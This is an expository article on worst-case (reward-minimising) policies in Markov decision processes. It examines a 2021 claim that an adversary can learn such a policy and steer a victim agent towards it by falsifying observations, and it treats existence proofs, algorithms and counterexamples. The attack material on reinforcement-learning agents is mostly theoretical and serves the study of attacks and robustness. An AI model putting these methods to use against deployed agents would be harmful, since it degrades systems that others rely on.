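# Worst-case policies in Markov decision processes, and whether an adversary with access to the environment can learn them

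## What is a worst-case policy, and what has been claimed about learning it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Most people who work with MDPs want the behaviour that earns the most reward, but people who study attacks on trained agents sometimes want the behaviour that earns the least, so that they can push someone else's agent towards it. Some of them take for granted that an attacker who can experiment in the environment, or who knows the domain well, can obtain that behaviour.

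### The parts of a Markov decision process

A state s describes the situation the agent is in, and an action a is something it can do there. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s.

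Rewards arrive one step at a time, so comparing policies requires a way to add them up. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of attacks on reinforcement learning agents, use the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. Another convention cuts experience into episodes. Jonckheere, Mignacco and Stoltz (2023), in *Policy Optimization via Adv2*, let every episode start in the same state and run for a fixed number of steps H, and they add the rewards up without any discount.

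The value V^π(s) is the accumulated reward an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a) + γV^π(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the agent's choices and over chance. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same average when the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have done, and follows π afterwards. Comparing the Q-values within one state therefore shows which single departures from π would help and which would hurt. V^π without a state means the value averaged over the possible starting states.

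### The policy that earns the least

A worst-case policy, written π⁻, is a policy with the lowest expected accumulated reward among all policies in the process. Its value is V⁻:

π⁻ ∈ argmin V^π, V⁻ = min V^π, both taken over all policies π

The definition uses ∈ because an MDP can have more than one worst-case policy. If an MDP gives the same reward everywhere, for example, every policy is a worst-case policy. An ε-worst policy is one whose expected accumulated reward is at most ε above V⁻. This term is useful because anyone who learns from experience will usually get close to the minimum without reaching it exactly.

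For many tasks, following π⁻ takes more than flailing about or doing nothing. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) compares attacks on agents that earn reward by moving towards a goal. Earlier attacks could make the agent stop, which left it with a small positive reward. An attack trained specifically to lower the total reward made the agent move away from the goal, and the reward became large and negative. Moving steadily in the wrong direction takes some skill, so an adversary who wants π⁻ may have to solve a control problem of its own.

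A Markov decision process with two states, s0 and s1, illustrates the definitions. Each state has two actions, the transitions are deterministic, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | safe | 1 | s0 |
| s0 | go | 2 | s1 |
| s1 | back | 0 | s0 |
| s1 | stay | −1 | s1 |

A policy that always takes the same action in a given state makes one choice in s0 and one in s1, so there are four such policies. The action with the highest immediate reward, "go", is also the only way into the state where the agent can lose reward.

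### Robust MDPs and adversarial MDPs are something else

The literature contains two well-developed subjects whose names invite confusion with worst-case policies.

In a robust MDP, "worst case" describes the environment. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a controller, who picks a policy π to earn as much as possible, and an adversary, who knows π and picks an environment κ from a permitted set to make it earn as little as possible:

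max over π of ( min over κ of the expected discounted reward )

Their motive is the gap between simulators and reality. An engineer trains a controller on a model that is probably a little wrong, and wants a policy that performs well even under the most damaging errors that seem plausible. If the permitted set contains only the true environment, the inner minimum has no effect and the problem becomes the ordinary search for the best policy, which is the opposite of searching for π⁻.

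The difficulties of robust MDPs also do not carry over to π⁻. Wang and colleagues examine 36 combinations of what the controller and the adversary may know and do. In some of them the dynamic programming principle fails, so one can no longer compute the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. They trace these failures to the controller's ability to learn, over a run, what kind of adversary it is facing. The definition of π⁻ has no second party to learn about, because the environment is fixed and a single policy does the minimising.

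In an adversarial MDP, the transitions stay fixed but the reward function changes from episode to episode, and an adversary may choose it. Jonckheere and colleagues credit this setting to two 2009 papers, one by Even-Dar and colleagues and the other by Yu and colleagues. In the version that Jonckheere and colleagues analyse, the adversary fixes the whole sequence of reward functions before the first episode. The learner is well-meaning and tries to keep its regret small, where regret is the total reward of the best single policy in hindsight minus the total reward of the policies the learner used. A worst-case policy, by contrast, is defined for one fixed reward function, and the adversary is the one trying to learn it.

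### The claim of 2021

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) are unusually explicit in assuming that an adversary can obtain π⁻. Their adversary slightly alters what a trained agent, the victim, observes at each step. The attack first trains a worst-case policy and then tries to make the victim imitate it. They call such policies "deceptive" and define them as those that minimise total reward on the MDP. They write that "the adversary can interact with the environment and learn a deceptive policy", and add that an adversary with some expert knowledge can also specify one.

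In principle, an adversary can learn a worst-case policy by training on the flipped reward −r, where r is the victim's reward. Changing the sign of the reward does not change the transitions, so each policy still visits the same states with the same probabilities, and its expected total reward changes sign. This reverses the ranking of policies, so the best policy under −r is the worst under r. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same identity for an attack that adds −2r to every reward r, which leaves −r.

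The identity relates the values of policies under two reward functions, but it does not determine which policy a particular learner will reach from its experience. The second paper illustrates this limit. It gives the flipped rewards to a victim that is still learning, whereas Qiaoben and colleagues use them to train the adversary's own policy. In tests on Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that learn to move, flipping the victim's rewards did about as much damage as a baseline attack, measured by the best policy the victim ever learned, and the paper concludes that it is not an efficient attack.

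The best argument that an adversary can learn a worst-case policy is still that flipping the sign of the rewards produces another MDP, and reinforcement learning has a good record of finding high-scoring policies in many MDPs. Anyone who trusts a training algorithm to find the best policy in the flipped MDP should trust it to find the worst in the original, because they are the same policy. The argument also assumes that the adversary has everything reinforcement learning needs to succeed. In particular, the adversary must see the victim's reward, or know it well enough to reconstruct it, in order to flip it.

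### How Qiaoben and colleagues measure an adversary

Qiaoben and colleagues turn the claim into a number. Let Π_adv be the set of policies accessible to the adversary. For any α ≥ 0, let Π⁻(α) be the set of policies that come within α of the worst:

Π⁻(α) = { π : V^π ≤ V⁻ + α }

These are the ε-worst policies, with α in the place of ε. An α̂-adversary is then an adversary for whom

α̂ = inf { α : Π_adv and Π⁻(α) have a policy in common }

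α̂ is the gap between the worst value in the MDP, V⁻, and the lowest value among the policies the adversary can access. If V⁻ is −50 and the lowest accessible value is −42, then α̂ = 8. Because α̂ is measured in units of reward, whether 8 is a large gap depends on the scale of rewards in the environment.

The strongest possible adversary is a 0-adversary, with α̂ = 0. According to Qiaoben and colleagues, an adversary is a 0-adversary if it "can learn a policy and obtain the flipped reward by exploring the environment" or if it has expert policies with the minimum reward.

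The claim about expert policies is true by definition, since an adversary who already has a worst-case policy does not need to learn one. Having such a policy is also a narrower condition than having the "expert knowledge" mentioned earlier. Someone may know that driving into a wall is bad for a car without being able to write down the policy that minimises its reward from every situation on the road.

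The claim relies mainly on learning, and its wording on that point is loose. Any training run yields some policy, but α̂ is 0 only if the runs produce policies whose values come arbitrarily close to V⁻. The earlier remark requires more, because it puts an exact minimiser in the accessible set. Qiaoben and colleagues give no conditions under which either happens, such as how large the environment may be, how many steps the adversary gets, whether it can reach every state that matters, or what kind of learning algorithm it runs. The claim is a comment on a definition and is not supported by a theorem. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat access the same way, giving the optimal policy as an example of what the accessible set contains once the adversary has access to the environment.

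The definition itself has two further gaps. First, it does not account for the resources an adversary needs, so one that needs a thousand episodes and one that needs more than anyone could ever run may both count as 0-adversaries. Second, α̂ depends only on which policies the set contains. An adversary whose large set of candidates includes the worst possible policy has α̂ = 0 even if it cannot tell which one that is.

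This looseness doesn't make the attack a bad one, and it matters less in practice than in theory. For their Atari experiments, Qiaoben and colleagues trained five deceptive policies for a million steps each and attacked with the one whose reward was the median of the five, to reduce variance. That is a sensible way to obtain a harmful target, but it gives no evidence that α̂ was 0. Their stated aim, to reach "the possibly worst models", is also more cautious than their definition. The formulas are loose in the same way. The set of deceptive policies comes from a minimum over all policies, while the π⁻ used in the attack comes from a minimum over the accessible ones. The two agree only if the claim holds.

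### Existence, learning and obedience

The claim that the adversary can learn a worst-case policy and lead the victim to it involves three questions, whose answers can differ within the same environment.

Whether π⁻ exists depends only on the MDP, not on what anyone knows about the environment. Qiaoben and colleagues write "argmin", which assumes that some policy attains the minimum. This assumption is safe in small finite problems but may fail when there are infinitely many states or actions.

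Whether an adversary can learn the worst-case policy π⁻ depends on the MDP, the adversary's access to the environment, its learning algorithm and how much experience it can gather. Even when a worst-case policy exists, learning it may take more experience than an adversary could realistically gather.

Whether a victim will follow π⁻ depends on the victim and on what the adversary is allowed to do to it. Even an adversary that knows π⁻ perfectly cannot use falsified observations to steer a victim that takes the same action whatever it sees. Qiaoben and colleagues assume the adversary is strong enough that the victim's behaviour under attack is itself a worst-case policy, and they call this assumption optimistic. Their formal bound on the victim's reward, however, accounts for the distance between the victim's behaviour under attack and the target policy. The bound adds α̂ to other terms that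 grow with this distance, and those terms remain when α̂ is set to 0.

Results on learning and results on obedience are easy to confuse because both refer to optimal adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* defines the optimal adversary as the one that drives a given agent to its lowest expected reward within a bounded set of perturbations. That reward is the minimum only for that agent and those perturbations, so it may be far above V⁻. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards, and shows that the attacker's problem is itself an MDP, built from the true environment and the victim's behaviour in it. It also proves that the attacker can find an optimal attack with an amount of computation, or a number of samples, that grows only polynomially with the size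 of the problem.

This proof is about learning how best to disturb one particular victim through one particular channel, so it does not establish the 2021 claim. Finding the best attack is the same problem as learning π⁻ if the attacker can dictate every action the victim takes. A weaker attacker may find its best attack without learning π⁻, or learn π⁻ and be unable to use it.

### What "access to the environment" can mean

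"Interact with the environment" could describe adversaries in very different positions. At least five kinds of access are at issue:

- Full model: the adversary knows T and r and can compute a policy without trying anything.
- Simulator: it can name any state and action and draw a next state and a reward.
- Episodes: it begins where the environment puts it and sees only the states its own actions lead to.
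- Logged data: it has a fixed record of earlier steps and cannot add to it.
- Watching a victim: it sees what the victim does, and perhaps what happens next, but chooses no actions.

In the two-state example, an adversary with a simulator can immediately test what "stay" does in s1. An adversary who plays episodes and is in s0 has to choose "go" first. One extra step is negligible here, but having to reach a state before testing it could greatly slow learning in an environment where the damaging states can be reached only through a long series of correct moves.

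These distinctions concern the environment, whereas attacks are usually classified by what the attacker knows about the victim. Schott and colleagues call attackers white-box if they know the victim's architecture, parameters and training data, and black-box if they have little or no such knowledge and must infer it from the victim's behaviour. Knowledge of the victim is largely independent of access to the environment. An attacker may know every parameter of the victim's network but be unable to try actions in the environment, or have a perfect simulator but know nothing about the victim. The two can overlap when the victim plans with an internal model of the environment, because a white-box attacker may then also learn the transition and reward functions, as Schott and colleagues note.

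Black-box attackers often train a surrogate, a model that imitates the victim's observed behaviour, and test their attacks on it. For someone looking for π⁻, a surrogate is a poor substitute for the environment because it copies an agent trained to earn reward. If the training went well, that agent spends little time in the states where the most reward can be lost.

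## Does a reward-minimising policy always exist, and how is it computed?

An adversary with the full model can compute π⁻ if it exists. When the MDP has finitely many states and actions and the discount factor is below 1, a worst-case policy always exists and can be chosen to take one fixed action in each state. With infinitely many states or actions, or without discounting, some simple-looking MDPs have no worst-case policy.

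### Flipping the sign of the reward

Write V^π_r for the value of policy π under the reward function r. In symbols, the sign flip described earlier is

min over π of V^π_r(s) = −( max over π of V^π_{−r}(s) )

Any theorem about best policies becomes a theorem about worst-case policies when applied to the negated reward, −r. This holds with or without discounting and for episodes of any length, provided the sums of rewards exist.

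*Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models* (Ross, 1972) uses a version of this trick to find a gambler's worst strategy. The gambler has i dollars, may bet any whole number of them, wins each bet with probability p, and wants to reach N dollars before going broke. The best strategy is "timid" play, which always bets one dollar, if p is at least 1/2, and "bold" play, which bets everything or just enough to reach N, whichever is less, if p is at most 1/2. The gambler's losses are the opponent's winnings, so the gambler's worst strategy is the one that is best for the opponent. Timid play is therefore worst when p is at most 1/2 and bold play is worst when p is at least 1/2, as long as the gambler never bets more than is needed to reach N.

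With 5 dollars, a target of 10 and p = 0.4, timid play succeeds about 12% of the time and bold play 40%. At p = 0.6 the figures are about 88% and 60%. An adversary who doesn't know p can't tell which of the two strategies makes success less likely.

### Why a finite discounted MDP has a worst-case policy

Minimising a reward is the same as maximising its negative, so the theorem that an optimal policy exists also implies that a reward-minimising policy exists. Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) treated the maximisation problem in the finite discounted case and credited its solution to Howard's 1960 book. There is also a short direct proof for the minimum, which yields the algorithms for computing it.

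Let V be any list of numbers, one for each state. Define an operation B that turns V into a new list:

(BV)(s) = min over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

This is the smallest total reward the agent can get from s if the adversary picks one action for it and the agent then receives V(s′) as a final reward.

Suppose two lists V and W differ by at most d in every state. For any given action, the expression in brackets changes by at most γd when W replaces V, because it contains γ times an average of the entries. If every number in a finite list moves by at most γd, the smallest one moves by at most γd too. Hence

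maxₛ |(BV)(s) − (BW)(s)| ≤ γ maxₛ |V(s) − W(s)|

An operation that shrinks all distances by a factor below 1 is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, applying B again and again to any starting list leads to one and the same list U, and this U is the only list that B leaves unchanged:

U(s) = min over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) U(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation with a minimum in place of the average over the policy's actions. It remains to connect U with policies.

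No policy can earn less than U. A minimum is never larger than an average, so under any policy π, U(s) is at most the expected first reward plus γ times the expected value of U in the next state. Using the same inequality in the next state, and in the one after that, gives after n steps

U(s) ≤ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ ] + γⁿ E[ U(sₙ) ]

The last term goes to zero as n grows, so U(s) ≤ V^π(s). This argument also holds when π depends on the past, so policies with memory can't have a value below U either.

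Some policy achieves U. Because the set of actions is finite, each state has an action that gives the minimum in the equation for U. Under a policy that always takes such an action, all the inequalities become equalities, so its value is exactly U(s).

U(s) is therefore the lowest value obtainable from s, written V⁻(s). The policy that attains it is deterministic (it never randomises) and stationary (it applies the same rule at every step). The same policy is worst from every starting state, so it is also worst for any weighting of the starting states.

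### The two-state example, solved

With the discount factor of 0.9, the four policies of the earlier two-state example have these values:

| Action in s0 | Action in s1 | Value from s0 | Value from s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | back | 10 | 9 |
| safe | stay | 10 | −10 |
| go | back | about 10.53 | about 9.47 |
| go | stay | −7 | −10 |

The worst-case policy is "go, stay". Staying in s1 forever gives a reward of −1 per step, for a discounted total of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. From s0, the agent first collects 2, so the total is 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7. These two values satisfy the Bellman equation with the minimum, because the other action in each state gives a higher value. In s0, "safe" would give 1 + 0.9 × (−7) = −5.3, compared with −7. In s1, "back" would give 0.9 × (−7) = −6.3, compared with −10.

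The best policy is "go, back", so the best and worst policies take the same action in s0 and differ only in s1. An adversary who tried to build π⁻ by avoiding the best policy's actions would choose "safe" in s0 and never do any harm.

Minimising each immediate reward also fails in s0. The lowest immediate reward there is the 1 for "safe", so a short-sighted adversary keeps the agent in s0 for ever, where its return is 10. That is only 0.53 below the best possible value, while the worst-case policy lowers the return by 17.53. From s0, "go, stay" is worth 2 − γ/(1 − γ) and "safe" for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so giving the agent 2 now in order to trap it leaves it with a lower return only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3.

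### When the number of steps is fixed

If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the calculation runs backwards from the end and needs no discount. Let W_k(s) be the lowest total reward obtainable from s with k steps left. Then W₀(s) = 0 and

W_k(s) = min over a of [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) W_{k−1}(s′) ]

Each line takes a minimum over finitely many actions, so a worst-case policy exists for every H. Its choice of action may have to depend on the number of steps left. With one step left in s0, the worst action in the example is "safe", which earns 1, while "go" earns 2. With two steps left, "safe" twice earns 2, while "go" followed by "stay" earns 2 − 1 = 1, so "go" is worse for the agent, and it remains so for any longer horizon.

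### Three ways to compute it

Value iteration applies B repeatedly, starting for example from zero. In the two-state example, the first sweep gives 1 and −1, the second gives 1.1 and −1.9, and the values then fall towards −7 and −10. From the second sweep on, the minimising actions are correct, but both values are still off by 10 × 0.9ⁿ after n sweeps, so getting within 0.01 takes 66 sweeps.

Policy iteration (Howard's method) updates a policy directly. It computes the exact value of the current policy by solving a system of linear equations, then switches every state to the action with the lowest Q-value, and stops when nothing changes. Starting from the best policy in the example, "go, back", the first round leads to "safe, stay" and the second to "go, stay". The method drops "go" in s0 and then returns to it because "go" becomes harmful only once the agent stays in s1.

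Linear programming treats the values as unknowns and looks for the largest list that respects all the one-step bounds:

maximise Σₛ V(s), subject to V(s) ≤ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a

Any V that satisfies these constraints is at or below V⁻(s), because applying B never lowers V and applying it repeatedly converges to V⁻(s). V⁻(s) also satisfies the constraints, so it is the solution. In the example, the constraint for "stay" gives V(s1) ≤ −10, and the one for "go" then gives V(s0) ≤ −7.

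An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations has a polynomial bound in the numbers of states and actions alone, and weakly polynomial if the bound also involves the number of digits in the rewards and probabilities. According to *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013), one sweep of value iteration takes at most a constant times n²m operations for n states and m actions. The best known bound on the number of sweeps, which the paper credits to Tseng, is polynomial in n, m, the number of digits and 1/(1 − γ). Value iteration is therefore weakly polynomial for a fixed discount factor, but the paper shows that it is not strongly polynomial. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) shows that value iteration is strongly polynomial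 for nearly optimal policies, so an adversary who needs only an ε-worst policy can compute one in strongly polynomial time.

Policy iteration never needs more rounds than value iteration, according to *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013), and it is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. That guarantee does not hold if the discount factor can approach 1 as the problem grows. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) construct deterministic MDPs with at most two actions per state in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. Earlier constructions of this kind used random transitions. In Zhong and Ye's MDPs, the successive policies follow the order of a binary counter, so each extra digit doubles the number of rounds.

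Dantzig's rule, borrowed from the simplex method for linear programs, avoids this problem. It changes the policy's action only at the state where a switch brings the largest improvement, then recomputes all the values. *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) covers exactly the class in which Howard's method can fail. For MDPs with random transitions and no fixed discount factor, *An Analysis of Primal-Dual Algorithms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2016) still listed as open whether any strongly polynomial algorithm exists.

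All these results concern best policies, and negating the rewards turns them into results about π⁻. The exponential examples are unlikely to matter to an adversary in practice. Zhong and Ye set the discount factor to 1 − 1/(4ᴺ r_max), where N is the number of states and r_max the largest reward before a final shift, so rewards some 4ᴺ steps away still matter. A far more common obstacle is the number of states. Thirty on-off variables produce over a billion states, and an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in that number can still be impractical. Adversaries in large environments therefore learn from samples rather than plan exactly, which raises the separate question of how many samples they need.

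### When no policy attains the minimum

The existence proof assumed finitely many actions so that some action attains each minimum. This can fail with infinitely many actions. For example, an MDP could have a single state and actions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where action n gives a reward of 1/n and leads back to the same state. Every policy has a positive return, but at a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing action n gives a return of 10/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The greatest lower bound is therefore 0, but no policy reaches it, so the "argmin" in the definition of π⁻ is empty.

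An ε-worst policy still exists here if V⁻ denotes the greatest lower bound, since any n above 10/ε gives one. More generally, Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, reports a 1965 result of David Blackwell's for discounted problems with bounded rewards. For any distribution of starting states and any ε > 0, some stationary policy comes within ε of the optimum from almost every starting state. With discounting, infinite action sets are therefore mostly a minor problem for an adversary who can tolerate a small error.

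Without discounting, a reward-minimising policy may not exist if there are infinitely many states, even with only two actions per state. Ross gives an example that he attributes to Ralph Strauch. Adapted for a minimiser, it has a chain of states 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state n the adversary can stop, which gives the agent −(1 − 1/n), or move on to state n + 1, which gives the agent 0. Stopping later always gives the agent a lower total, but never stopping gives it 0, so no policy attains the greatest lower bound of −1.

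Without discounting, an adversary who follows the Bellman equation in this chain does no harm. The infimum of the obtainable values is −1 from every state, and with these values "move on" is the minimising action everywhere, so the adversary never stops. With γ = 0.9 this problem disappears because delay reduces the damage. From state 1, the most harmful choice is then to stop in state 4, which gives the agent a discounted return of about −0.55.

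Loops cause a different problem when rewards are undiscounted. In a maze that gives the agent a reward of −1 on every step until it finds the exit, the best policy has a finite value, minus the length of the shortest way out, but a policy that walks in circles forever has a total reward of minus infinity. A policy that received −2 on every step forever would have the same total, so total reward can't rank the two policies, and "within ε of the minimum" has no meaning. A time limit or a discount factor restores a finite minimum.

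Discounted and undiscounted sums of reward are easy to mix up. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* includes a grid world in which an adversary repeatedly leads an agent into a trap worth −1, and gives the agent's reward as −∞. The paper sets γ to 0.9 for this example. With that discount, an agent that lost 1 at every step would lose 10 in total, so −∞ must be the undiscounted sum.

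*Convergent Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk, 1975) gives a condition that rules out such cases in undiscounted MDPs with finitely many states and actions. If the expected sum of the absolute rewards is finite under every policy, a stationary optimal policy exists. The condition still holds when the rewards are negated, so a stationary worst-case policy exists too. A task meets this condition if every policy reaches an end within a bounded expected time. The maze doesn't meet it, because an agent can avoid the exit for ever.

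### Non-negative and non-positive rewards

The chain and the maze both have rewards of zero or below. This matters because, without discounting, minimising rewards that are never positive is a different problem from minimising rewards that are never negative. The classical literature treats the two cases separately and names them for a decision-maker who maximises, so the names are reversed for the adversary. Minimising non-negative rewards is the same as maximising non-positive ones, which *Negative dynamic programming* (Strauch, 1966) studies. Minimising non-positive rewards corresponds to the "positive" case, which Blackwell studied in 1967.

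If rewards are never negative, and there are countably many states with finitely many actions in each, then any policy that picks minimising actions in the Bellman equation is a worst-case policy. This is Strauch's theorem, in the form Ross proves. To see why it holds, suppose the adversary follows such a policy for n steps and then switches to one that comes very close to the lowest possible total reward. The total over the whole run is then within ε of the lowest possible. Rewards after the switch can't be negative, so the first n steps contribute at most the lowest total plus ε. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds if the adversary never switches.

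The argument fails when rewards are never positive, because all the damage may then come after the switch. In the chain, the adversary keeps postponing the damage and so never does any. With non-negative rewards, an adversary who can postpone every reward for ever achieves the lowest possible total, zero.

Blackwell's own example, which Peerzada describes, shows that without discounting even a nearly worst stationary policy can be missing. In minimising terms, the adversary in state n can cash in, which costs the agent 2ⁿ − 1 in total, or gamble. The gamble leads to state n + 1 with probability 1/2 and ends the process without any loss with probability 1/2. Gambling k times before cashing in costs the agent, on average,

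2⁻ᵏ (2ⁿ⁺ᵏ − 1) = 2ⁿ − 2⁻ᵏ

so the damage from state n can come arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ. A deterministic stationary policy either never cashes in, and does no damage, or cashes in at some particular n, where it falls short by exactly 1. No such policy is within, say, half a point of the limit in every state. A policy that remembers where it started and counts its gambles can be.

The loss is small as a proportion of the possible damage. A policy that gambles below state n₀ and cashes in at n₀ and above achieves at least the fraction 1 − 2^(−n₀) of that damage from every state. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, proved more generally that in the positive case, for any fraction below 1, some stationary policy achieves that fraction from almost every starting state. If an exactly optimal policy exists, then a stationary optimal policy also exists,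 according to the abstract of a 1970 paper by Blackwell, reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica.

When rewards are non-negative, minimising them makes it harder to compute a worst-case policy, more than it threatens the policy's existence. Ross gives an example with two states. In the first, the adversary can make the agent wait, which pays 0 and changes nothing, or leave, which pays 1 and leads to a second state where all rewards are 0. Waiting for ever earns 0, so it is the worst-case policy. But the value of leaving, 1, also solves the Bellman equation, since min(0 + 1, 1 + 0) = 1. Policy iteration that starts from "leave" therefore finds no improvement and may stop there. With a discount factor γ below 1, waiting would be valued at γ × 1, which is less than 1, and the false solution would disappear. For finite problems, Ross proves that a policy is safe from this error if every other action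 looks strictly worse than the one it chooses.

Value iteration can also converge to the wrong value if there are infinitely many actions. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, give an example that shows this, though they use it for another purpose. In reward-minimising form, the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1, but the adversary can delay it by any finite number of steps. The true minimum is therefore 1. However, for every k the adversary can pick a delay longer than k steps, so value iteration from zero returns 0 after every sweep and converges to 0. Maitra and Sudderth show that continuing the iteration through the transfinite ordinals corrects this, but that procedure can't be run as an algorithm. They also prove that for every ε some policy depending only on the state and the time comes within ε of the optimum.

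### Continuous actions

Many attacks on simulated robots involve actions that are real numbers, such as the torque at a joint, so the finite existence theorem doesn't apply. For discounted problems with bounded rewards and countably many states, three conditions replace finiteness. The set of actions in each state must be compact, which for a set of real vectors means bounded and including its boundary. The reward must be lower semicontinuous in the action, meaning that it never jumps upwards at the limit of a sequence of actions. The transition probabilities must change continuously with the action. The expression inside the minimum is then lower semicontinuous too, so it attains its minimum on the compact set of actions, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

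Each of the first two conditions can fail on its own. If the available actions have rewards 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, there is no minimum because the set of actions lacks its limit. Adding that limit as an action with reward 0 makes the set compact and provides a minimum. If instead the actions are all numbers from 0 to 1, and action a has reward a except that action 0 has reward 1, the set is compact but there is still no minimum, because the reward jumps upwards at 0.

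These conditions don't suffice without discounting, as Hordijk shows with a three-state example. In the first state, the adversary chooses probabilities a and b subject to a + b ≤ 1 and b ≤ √a. The process moves with probability a to a state where the agent loses 1, and with probability b to a state where the agent loses 2. Otherwise it stays in the first state and the agent loses nothing. Both of the other states end the process. Unless a and b are both 0, the expected loss is (a + 2b)/(a + b). If b = √a, this approaches 2 as a approaches 0. But at a = 0, b must also be 0, so the process never leaves the first state and the agent loses nothing. Policies can therefore bring the expected reward arbitrarily close to −2, but none attains it, even though the action set is compact and the rewards are continuous.

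Hordijk also gives sufficient conditions. One of them, restated for a minimiser, requires compactness, lower semicontinuity, and that no immediate reward is ever zero. Together with his standing assumption that absolute rewards have a finite sum, the last requirement rules out waiting at zero reward, which the counterexample depends on.

Papers on attacks usually deal with existence in a sentence. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* relies on a textbook theorem that holds "under mild regularity assumptions". *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that deterministic optimal attackers exist for a related problem in which the adversary can alter only what a victim observes. The regularity assumptions are mild in practice, since torques have limits and most simulators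 use a discount factor or a time limit.

### Why 1 − r is not the same as −r

Many learning algorithms expect rewards between 0 and 1. If r already lies in this range, −r doesn't, and replacing r by 1 − r looks like a tidy way to reverse the ranking of policies. It works only if all policies produce episodes of the same length. Without discounting, the new total is the number of steps minus the old total, so

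V^π_{1−r} = E[ episode length under π ] − V^π_r

A learner that maximises the total of 1 − r can raise its score by prolonging the episode as well as by collecting less reward. Suppose "quit" ends an episode after one step with reward 0, while "work" takes ten steps with reward 0.5 each. The total rewards are 0 and 5, so "quit" is the worst-case policy. Under −r the totals become 0 and −5, and the learner correctly picks "quit". Under 1 − r they become 1 and 5, so the learner picks "work", the policy with the highest original reward.

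In a balancing task that gives a reward of 1 for every step before a fall, an adversary trained on 1 − r receives zero at every step, so all policies tie and it has nothing to learn from. Trained on −r, it would learn to fall as soon as possible.

The shift is harmless in a discounted process that never ends, since every policy gains the same constant, 1/(1 − γ). Zhong and Ye use such a shift to make all the rewards in their examples non-negative. The difference between non-negative and non-positive rewards therefore matters little with discounting, because adding a constant can turn one case into the other. In an undiscounted process that never ends, this gain would be infinite.

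Episodes of varying length need padding before the shift. If no episode lasts longer than H steps, the process can stay in a final state with r = 0 until step H, and each of these idle steps then has a shifted reward of 1 − 0 = 1. With H = 10, "quit" has a shifted return of 10 and "work" still has 5, which restores the right order.

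## What is the optimal attack when the adversary can only disturb a fixed victim?

A worst-case policy dictates every action, but few adversaries have that much control. For instance, an adversary that can only add a little noise to a camera image cannot directly choose the victim's actions. Its optimal attack is the allowed attack that gives the victim the lowest expected reward. If the victim is fixed, meaning that its policy does not change during the attack, finding an optimal attack amounts to solving an MDP. This MDP is different from the victim's and often much larger.

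### The victim as part of the environment

Suppose the adversary can falsify what the victim observes but cannot touch the environment. In the true state s it shows the victim a false state ŝ, which it picks from a set N(s) of permitted ones. Often N(s) contains every state within some distance κ of s, and κ is then called the perturbation radius. The victim draws its action from π(· | ŝ), and the environment responds to that action in the true state. The adversary therefore faces the transition probabilities

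T̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) T(s′ | s, a)

and, if it wants the victim to earn little, the expected reward

r̂(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) r(s, a)

Both depend only on the true state and the false one, so the Markov property holds. The adversary can treat the victim's choice as part of the environment's randomness. The result is the attacker's MDP, whose states are the original states and whose actions are the false states. If the victim changed its policy during the attack, T̂ would change too, and there would no longer be a single MDP to solve.

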